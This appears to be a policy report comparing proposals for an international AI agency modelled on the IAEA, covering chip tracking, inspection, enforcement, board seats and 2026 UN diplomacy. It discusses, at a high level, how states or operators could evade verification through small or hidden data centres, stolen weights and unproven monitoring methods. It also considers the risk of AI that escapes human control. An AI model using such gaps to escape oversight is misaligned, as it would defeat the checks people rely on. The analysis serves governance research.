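In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their post, *Governance of superintelligence*, described an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards, and limit how they used their models. It would cover only projects above a certain level of capability or compute. Companies could first follow such rules voluntarily, and national governments could then impose them. They did not say who would run the authority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, cites the post as the example of a proposed IAEA-like body.

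The next month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, also supported the idea. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), nobody at the time offered a substantive plan for how such an agency would work.

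### Red lines and certified countries

In 2021, before these announcements, Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, described a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency in his book *We, the Robots?* and a related article. States would still regulate AI themselves, while the agency would coordinate their work, promote peaceful uses, and enforce a few global "red lines". The main red lines would prohibit weapons that lack meaningful human control and AI systems that people might be unable to control or contain. The agency would thus have a double mandate like the IAEA's, promoting peaceful uses while guarding against these dangerous systems instead of nuclear weapons.

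Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different model in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, published in August 2023. Their International AI Organisation would certify countries instead of companies or AI projects. Each country would supervise its own AI industry, and the organisation would check whether that country's rules and supervision met international standards.

Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well a country's authorities oversee its airlines, and other governments can restrict flights from a country that falls short. Trager and colleagues also borrowed from the bodies that set standards for shipping and for preventing money laundering.

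Suppose a company in Norland trains a powerful model without doing the required safety tests. The organisation would ask whether Norland's regulator had adequate rules and enforced them. If not, Norland could lose its certificate. Other states could then ban imports of goods made using AI from Norland, and refuse to sell it specialised chips. The organisation could require every certified country to apply both bans, so that none of them could profit by continuing to trade with Norland. The plan covers only civilian AI.

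### An "IAEA for AI" backed by an "NPT for AI"

A proposal by the Cambridge researcher Belfield, published online in July 2025, follows the nuclear system more closely. An International AI Agency would set standards and check that countries and companies met them. A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would cut off chip supplies to countries that did not meet the standards.

The plan starts with national law, which would require a company to notify its government before any training run above a set threshold. Several governments had set this at about 10²⁶ calculations, which by Belfield's figures is five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Over time, governments could also require a risk assessment before the run, reports on the use of large data centres, and independent tests before the model's release.

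The agency would bring these national rules into line with one another. It would have the same three tasks as the IAEA: developing standards, monitoring and inspecting, and sharing the benefits of the technology. Those benefits could include training and computing equipment for countries that have little of either. Belfield takes the wording of the agency's double mandate almost directly from the IAEA Statute.

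Inspection would develop in stages:

1. The agency would compare companies' published safety policies with national rules and the findings of independent auditors.
2. It would monitor data centres remotely, using cryptographic methods that reveal whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing.
3. Its auditors would visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that someone had tampered with the monitoring.

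The visits in the third stage resemble an IAEA inspector's check of seals and cameras, and are limited to a few racks to protect trade secrets. All these checks are routine or random, and none requires suspicion of cheating. Belfield treats on-site inspection as a distant goal, and points out that governments did not agree on INFCIRC/153 until the IAEA was thirteen years old.

The Secure Chips Agreement would penalise countries that did not comply with the agency's standards. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to them. The NPT similarly forbids its parties to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply.

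If Norland ignored its company's secret training run, the company's existing chips would keep working, but it could not buy new ones. Belfield expects this to hurt, because chips are soon out of date and a company without the latest ones cannot compete for long. Supplies would resume if Norland complied and the other members agreed that it had.

This depends on the few companies that make the chips and chipmaking machinery, which are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. To catch smuggling, members would give each advanced chip an identity number and record every transfer in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then check samples of the registry against the chips in data centres.

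Belfield does not describe a governing board. Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of the rivalry between the United States and China, American fears of espionage, and Chinese objections to existing export controls. By contrast, the Soviet Union helped negotiate the IAEA's Statute.

O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", takes its name from Eisenhower's speech and uses much the same incentive. As Hatz describes it, participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stayed out.

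### Routine and special inspections through the chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) applies the IAEA's inspection categories to AI most directly. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, focuses mainly on "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Many developing countries rely on these models because they cannot train their own. Gomes argues that if governments simply restrict them, people will get them through channels that nobody can monitor. Gomes therefore proposes leaving the models open and putting the checks in the chips that run them.

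A secure unit on or beside each chip would produce signed records that outsiders could verify, a process known as attestation. The records and accompanying declarations would cover:

- how much compute a training run used
- the general type of model and its size
- whether the developer had completed the required safety tests
- any limits the developer had declared on where and how people could use the model

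Norland's fuel plant keeps its own records, but Gomes wants the chips to generate the basic records automatically, with reviewers checking them at set intervals. Regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) would do much of the checking for developing countries, so that those countries would not have to depend on inspectors from richer ones.

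Four things would lead to closer scrutiny, which Gomes calls the functional equivalent of a special inspection:

- patterns of computing that do not match what the operator declared
- credible reports from third parties that someone is breaking the rules
- a missing attestation report
- a training run above a size that governments had agreed on

The first three are grounds for suspicion, much like the inadequate information that can justify a special inspection by the IAEA. Under the fourth, a company that openly declared a very large run could receive extra scrutiny without being under suspicion, similar to how the IAEA inspects a plant more often when it handles more material.

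The consequences would also come in steps. If Norland's company reported a small run but its chips recorded a large one, the company would first have to correct the problem and accept more monitoring. If it kept breaking the rules, it would lose its certification, which would limit its use of other computing systems in the scheme. The most serious cases would go to a "multilateral enforcement body". Gomes compares its role to the Security Council's but does not say which body it would be. States could then restrict exports or cut off access to shared computing facilities, which the agency could not do itself.

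Gomes would give civil-society organisations formal seats in the oversight system and let them read the audit logs and challenge decisions before independent reviewers. Slowing down chips remotely or revoking their licences would need authorisation from several parties, so no government or manufacturer could do it alone. The rules would expire unless members renewed them. Gomes does not say which countries would sit on the governing body.

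### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt the most dangerous AI development until it could proceed safely, but people could keep using existing AI applications.

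The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². The threshold for the ban is one hundredth of the level at which Belfield would have companies start notifying their governments, and about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The treaty would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

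Inspectors would track AI chips and check what they were used for. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Suspected secret sites would be subject to "challenge inspections", a term from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The draft goes furthest on enforcement. Members could take "protective actions" if there were credible evidence that a country or group was trying to build superintelligence. These actions might include sabotaging its computers or destroying its chips by military force. The IAEA Statute gives member states no such right, so a state that wants to use force against a suspected weapons programme has to justify it under other law, as Israel and the United States did over Iran.

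### The proposals side by side

The table compares the four proposals made since 2023.

| Proposal | Who governs | Who checks what | What leads to a closer look | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues (2023) | An organisation of states | The organisation reviews national rules and regulators, which supervise companies | A review of whether a country deserves certification | The country loses its certificate, and others restrict trade with it |
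| Belfield (2024) | No board described; probably American allies at first | The agency monitors companies and large data centres, and countries' compliance with its standards | Routine monitoring and random audits | Members stop selling the country advanced chips |
| Gomes (2026) | No list of member states; formal seats for civil society | Chips record training runs, and regional and international reviewers check the records | Odd computing patterns, outside reports, missing records or a very large run | More monitoring, then loss of certification, then referral to an enforcement body |
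| MIRI (2025) | A coalition led by the United States and China | Treaty inspectors track chips, training runs and forbidden research | Suspicion of a secret site | Members may act against the project, including by force |

The four proposals also differ in whom they would hold responsible. Trager and colleagues would judge the country. Gomes starts with whoever runs the computers and involves governments mainly at the end. Belfield's agency would monitor companies, but the main international penalty would fall on the whole country, including companies that had done nothing wrong.

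Neither Belfield nor Gomes settles who would have a seat and a vote, the question that took up much of the negotiation over the IAEA's own Statute. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared the IAEA with four other security arrangements to find lessons for AI. They conclude that an AI body would have to represent the world's interests while acknowledging the role of the leading AI powers, but they leave the design of such a board to future work. One alternative to the IAEA's designated seats is to elect every member, as the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons do for its 41-member Executive Council.

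A few researchers would go beyond inspection altogether. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the Lilienthal panel's 1946 idea of international control.

### Where governments stand at the end of 2026

No worldwide body can inspect an AI company, data centre or model without permission. Governments and companies have set up several forums and made several sets of promises since 2025, but none grants this power.

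The UN General Assembly created two institutions in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, according to the United Nations in India, and assesses research so that all countries have the same evidence. It has to rely on what companies and researchers choose to disclose. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments discuss what to do with companies, academics and civil society also taking part. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, when the panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026)). Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

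Pressure for something stronger grew in September. On 14 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called voluntary self-regulation by the companies "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Three days later Time magazine published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, by Robinson and Üzümcü (2026). Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, once held Türk's post and chaired The Elders when they backed an IAEA for AI in 2023. Ahmet Üzümcü managed an international inspectorate as head of the chemical weapons organisation. They argue that the world has governed other global risks, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

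Governments took up the subject at the UN the following week. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from an advocacy group that supports mandatory licences for AI companies. On 23 September the heads of two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Security Council that they supported international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

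Trump then made an agreement directly with the companies, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several chief executives signed on 29 September. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Those auditors may see more of a frontier company's work than any international official does, but the companies hire them, and they do not report to an international body.

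The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He also wanted to require companies to accept its principles before selling in a market.

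Guterres made his most specific request on 23 November, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He asked member states to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models". He wanted states to finish it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

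The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asks governments and companies to invest more in developing countries' ability to build and use AI. Participants also suggested regional pools of chips that several countries could share. Both ideas are closer to the IAEA's promotional work than to its safeguards. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted small states to have more direct control. She said a country that buys access to an AI model should make being able to cut the model off in an emergency a condition of the sale.

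The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He cited nuclear energy, aviation and medicine as technologies that people trust because their makers are held to account. The reported outline of his framework includes independent oversight, but it does not specify who would carry it out, whether they could enter a data centre, or what would happen to a country that refused. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to answer those questions.

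## Which parts of the IAEA's structure would work for AI

The idea of an IAEA for AI drew objections within weeks of OpenAI's post in May 2023. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. He wrote that nobody had yet established how AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk. They preferred to learn from the US Food and Drug Administration, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises the world's radio rules.

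Opinion inside the companies has shifted a long way since then. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, and that nearly 1,400 AI company employees have signed a statement asking for tools to "pace" it. But President Trump showed no interest, and China's foreign ministry called the warnings "fearmongering", so Stewart's condition is still unmet in the governments that matter most. An AI agency may not need to meet it to start modestly, though. The IAEA's first safeguards covered little more than what states volunteered, and Röhrlich thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb.

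### Counting chips instead of uranium

Afina and Lewis's technical objection is harder to answer. Nuclear material leaves physical traces, but an AI model is software. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. If someone at Norland's AI company copies the weights onto a memory stick, the original stays where it was, so no yearly balance would show a loss.

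Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban would be "practically impossible". He cited the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users, and how easily AI spreads and fits into other systems.

Defenders of the IAEA analogy mostly propose counting AI chips, which very few companies can make, instead of trying to track software. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and that three companies make the specialised memory. Belfield notes that nuclear goods under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps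 in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies.

Chips give inspectors less evidence than uranium does. Uranium enriched to 60% stays enriched, so an inspector who arrives a month late can still measure it, but a chip used for a forbidden training run last month looks the same as one used to run a customer chatbot. Chips also emit no radiation, so a hidden store of them is harder to find.

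How much this matters depends on the size of the site. The next table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of what an outsider could see with rough estimates of training times. The estimates are based on an assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second for one H100 chip, about 40% of its peak.

| Chips at the site | Power | What an outsider could see | Time for 10²⁶ calculations | Time for 10²⁴ calculations |
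|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant far too large for the building | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 80 years | 290 days |

Satellites can therefore help a good deal in enforcing a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which Belfield would have companies notify their governments. They would help little with MIRI's proposed ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, because a data centre that looks like a hospital could exceed that limit in a month. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000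 chips. A state could also link several small sites into one training run.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory, which is probably the better approach. Inspectors would then need to search only for chips sold before the agreement began, so the first declaration would be the hardest to check, as it was in North Korea in 1992. Researchers using public information have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave about a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. That is enough for many forbidden training runs, although an inspectorate with access to sales records should be able to trace more.

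An AI agency would also struggle to define a significant quantity. The IAEA has kept its figure of 8 kg for plutonium because the physics does not change. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) objects that AI capabilities have no measurable equivalent of nuclear material. Computing power is only a proxy, and better methods keep reducing how much a given capability requires. Four draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a thousandfold difference.

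Counting chips does nothing about model weights that have already leaked. An agency could require strong security around the most capable models' weights, but Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reliably stop criminal gangs or its own insiders from stealing them. Once a company publishes a model's weights, security can no longer restrict who has them, so any check on the model has to come before its release.

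### What inspectors could verify now

Scher and Thiergart think that, with a state's consent, inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Most other methods in their survey need years of development.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six separate ways to check on large-scale computing. Three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that copy data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. A determined state could probably get round all three until researchers solve many problems.

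Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing what they are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, it expects only limited verification even then.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods by how ready they are and similarly finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Expert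 estimates for hardware methods in general, collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Some newer designs avoid waiting for new chips by recording evidence first and examining it later. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that log the traffic between chips and commit the operator to that record. Inspectors would then check random parts of the record on a machine with no outside connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers another way to collect such raw evidence. The secure mailboxes at fuel plants also store evidence for inspectors to examine later.

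One way to check a record is to rerun part of the declared work and see whether the results match. In 2026 the engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot of this on a single rack of chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing was testing verification methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the failures too. Amodo has an interest in the field's success, and a rack holds only a few dozen chips, while a large data centre holds tens of thousands. Even so, these tests provide a kind of evidence that has been missing.

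Baker (2023) argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* that, with enough preparation, checking AI agreements need not be harder than the problems arms control has already managed. That seems right for very large training runs, but Kozyulin's phrase "practically impossible" fairly describes any attempt to police everything people do with AI.

### Companies, trade secrets and the states that rely on them

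The IAEA has always inspected private companies, and West German and Japanese firms worried about their secrets as AI companies do now. An AI company has more to lose, because its most valuable secret is a file that an inspector could carry away. Wasil and colleagues record that the United States rejected a method for verifying the ban on biological weapons partly because of concerns about proprietary information.

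Recent chips have a feature called "confidential computing", which lets a company and an inspector agree on a test program, each supply private data, and see only the result. The inspector can therefore test a model without seeing its weights or showing the company the test questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says this already works for some purposes but is probably not secure against every state. For the most sensitive checks, rival governments could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre.

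Another possibility is to put people inside the companies. Leicht and Singer describe a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to give outside evaluators access to a company's internal models, logs and messages. These evaluators would learn far more than an IAEA inspector who visits for a few days, but they might also grow close to the people they check. Gomes lists capture by industry among the risks for any AI institution. The IAEA also depends on industry for expertise, but it can draw on many more countries than an AI agency could.

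IAEA safeguards apply to a state's territory, which suits a fuel plant better than an AI company, because a company that faces inspection in one country can rent computing power in another. The advisory board describes a fix in which developers would notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and the data centre's owner would check the notice before providing the chips.

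National security is a harder problem. Leicht and Singer call American AI companies central collaborators in their government's security work, so inspectors might ask to see a data centre that also serves an intelligence agency. The IAEA's model agreement deals with a similar problem by letting a state take uranium out of safeguards for submarine fuel. The same exception for AI would ruin the system, because a government could exempt any training run by calling it military. Keeping security work at separate sites would be safer, and Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive places where possible.

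### Who is "most advanced" in AI?

If an AI agency copied the IAEA's rule for designated seats, it would give ten seats to the member states most advanced in AI, plus one to any of the eight geographic areas that had no state among those ten. Which states got seats would depend heavily on how the agency defined "advanced".

| Indicator | Countries with the clearest claim | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
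| Computing power | United States, then probably China | China has about 1.12 million of 20.2 million advanced chips; public figures do not rank the countries below it |
| Leading models | United States, China | Eight more seats would go to countries well behind these two |
| Chip production | Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands, United States, Japan | Taiwan belongs to neither the UN nor the IAEA, and China would oppose its admission |

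The United States would qualify on every measure, and China almost certainly would too, though it would rank much lower for chip production. The choice of indicator mainly decides who gets the other eight seats. The Netherlands has an excellent claim if the indicator includes chipmaking machines, but an ordinary one if it is based on AI models. Belgium was in a similar position in 1955 because of its uranium.

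Even computing power can be counted in two ways. If an American company owns a data centre in the Gulf, counting by owner would credit the United States, while counting by location would help the host country towards a board seat, and governments would soon notice which method favoured them.

The area rule would also have a larger effect than it does at the IAEA. If the first ten members came only from North America, Western Europe and the Far East, the board would have to add one each from Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, and South East Asia and the Pacific, for a total of 15 designated seats. Several of these five members might have no large AI industry, which would weaken the technical case for their seats, but the seats would give their regions a permanent voice.

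An AI agency could avoid some of the IAEA Board's long argument over criteria by fixing the indicators and their weights in advance, publishing the data, and repeating the calculation every few years. Countries would still argue over the weights, but only once, before they knew exactly who would benefit.

A harder question is whether the United States and China would join an AI board on which neither had a veto. Both accept this at the IAEA, where they are protected by their exemption from mandatory inspections and their Security Council vetoes. On an AI board, they would be the main subjects of inspection. The history is also discouraging. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from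 getting the bomb.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. New government talks on AI safety were one of the main results of their May 2026 summit, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The same month, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on how the two countries might check each other's promises.

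The two governments would almost certainly refuse a board that could halt their companies' work by majority vote, but they might accept one that could only establish whether a declaration was true. Another option is a joint commission in which both sides must agree, as in the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons. Such a commission suits two rivals, but either can stop it from working. Russia, for example, stopped inspections under the last of these treaties in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later.

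### No exemption for the leading powers

The NPT's exemption for the five nuclear-weapon states makes some sense if the aim is to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. A similar exemption would defeat the purpose of an AI agency, because the most capable models come from American and Chinese companies. Rost also objects to the nuclear-armed states' exemption on principle, as a form of domination, meaning power that those subject to it cannot effectively challenge.

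Great powers have accepted intrusive inspection when it applied to both sides. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same ban to all 193 members. A member that suspects another of breaking it can request a challenge inspection, which may begin at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. China has some experience with international inspectors because it admits the IAEA to civilian nuclear plants alongside its own regulators (*Local detours on a narrow path*).

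These examples make reciprocal inspection more plausible but do not show that either government wants it now. Belfield expects an agreement to begin with America's allies, which could develop methods and train inspectors but would leave about half of the problem unaddressed.

### What the agency could offer

The NPT promised nuclear technology in return for inspection. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats the IAEA's combination of inspection and technical assistance as a blueprint for AI. This combination could work well for most countries. An agency might offer computing time, training, or help with using AI in hospitals and farming, which would give Norland a reason to join even if it never built a large model.

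Sharing AI technology carries risks, as sharing reactors did. Harack and colleagues note that a state can send chips or knowledge abroad only if it can tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse them. Giving access to finished models over the internet is safer than giving chips because the supplier can withdraw it, but this also makes it less valuable to a government that fears dependence.

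None of this would attract the United States, which does not need an agency's help to get chips, but it might want information about China. Vice President JD Vance, asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, said he did not know, because China might not pause too (AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). With reliable inspections, the United States could check whether China had paused.

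China has a more concrete reason to bargain, because American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if suppliers could verify how buyers used their chips, narrower rules could replace blanket bans. China would then be able to buy more chips from American companies, which would gain customers. The United States would need a great deal of trust in the verification before it agreed, so this incentive depends on the verification methods that are least ready.

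### Keeping up with the technology

Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol, and each state then had to decide separately whether to accept it. The computing power used to train leading AI models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in six years. The 1999 amendment on Board seats is a worse precedent, because it is still not in force.

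But the IAEA does some things quickly. The Board acted within days over North Korea in 1993, and the staff have changed their methods many times without a new treaty. Delay comes mostly from rules that need each state's consent. An AI treaty could put its thresholds and technical methods in an annex that the board reviews every year and can change by vote. States would need to accept this when they joined, or the agency would have to argue with each of them separately, as the IAEA did with Iran over Code 3.1. The EU's AI law is an incomplete model, because it allows changes to its threshold of 10²⁵ calculations but, as Ansari notes, sets no formula for making them.

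There is also a case for starting before the tools are ready, because only a few companies make advanced chips today and Ansari expects that advantage to shrink. Gomes cites a proposal for the United States and China to set up an initial agency by 2028. Ansari estimates that chips with built-in meters will not be widespread until the early 2030s, so such an agency would begin with visits and cameras.

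### What Iran suggests about enforcement

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, supports an IAEA for AI and thinks chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. But in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he points out that almost nobody doubted the inspectors' main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". Having good information did not settle how to respond to a country that would not follow the rules.

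Brundage also identifies a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but they could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about that. An AI agency might track the ten largest data centres and still not know that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up automated research. It could also have very little time to respond. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year from a bomb, while Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could conceivably take hours or even seconds. He hopes that AI systems themselves could help with auditing, but says nobody knows how well this would work.

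Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, finds the same weakness in the control of chemical weapons. The member states suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Wasil still thinks verification is worth having. Agreements rarely hold forever, but even a few decades of fairly good compliance would give researchers time to make advanced AI safer.

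Belfield's proposed chip cut-off would give an AI agency a stronger penalty than any the IAEA has, and suppliers could apply it without waiting for the Security Council. Inside a monitored data centre, an operator can also cut the power to every chip from a single point. These measures would hurt a country like Norland much more than the United States, which controls many of the supplies, or China, if it learns to make enough good chips of its own.

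Inspection could make conflict more dangerous, because a register of data centres can also be used as a list of targets. Iran made this complaint about its uranium. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would report only a general location. This would help a little, but a site with thousands of chips is visible from space. An AI treaty should therefore explicitly protect declared sites from attack, which IAEA safeguards agreements do not do.

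### Features to copy, adapt or leave out

| Feature of the IAEA system | For an AI agency | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff establish facts and member states judge them | Copy | The figures on Iran's declared uranium stayed credible among governments that disagreed about the response |
| Random checks of records submitted in advance | Copy | The method suits computing logs as well as fuel plants, and inspectors see only a small part of the data |
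| Accounting for nuclear material | Adapt | Inspectors can count chips from the factory onwards, but also need records of what the chips did |
| Significant quantities | Adapt | A computing threshold loses its meaning as methods improve, so it needs regular revision |
| Designated seats | Adapt | Published indicators would keep the sitting members from choosing themselves |
| Majority votes without a veto | Adapt | The United States and China might accept them for findings of fact, but hardly for penalties |
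| A state's right to refuse inspectors | Adapt | Iran used it to remove enrichment specialists, so an AI treaty should limit refusals in each speciality |
| Help in return for inspection | Adapt | It would attract most countries, but the leading powers need assurance about each other |
| Wider access through a voluntary protocol | Adapt | Short-notice visits to undeclared sites belong in the first agreement, because states with something to hide can decline a later one |
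| Yearly contributions from members | Adapt | A cash reserve would keep late payers from stopping inspections |
| Exemption for the leading powers | Leave out | Most of the risk comes from their companies |
| Each state's consent to technical updates | Leave out | The rules would fall behind the technology |
| Withdrawal at three months' notice with nothing to return | Leave out | A state could build up chips under inspection and then use them freely |
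| Sole reliance on the Security Council to compel | Leave out | The two leading AI powers both have a veto there |
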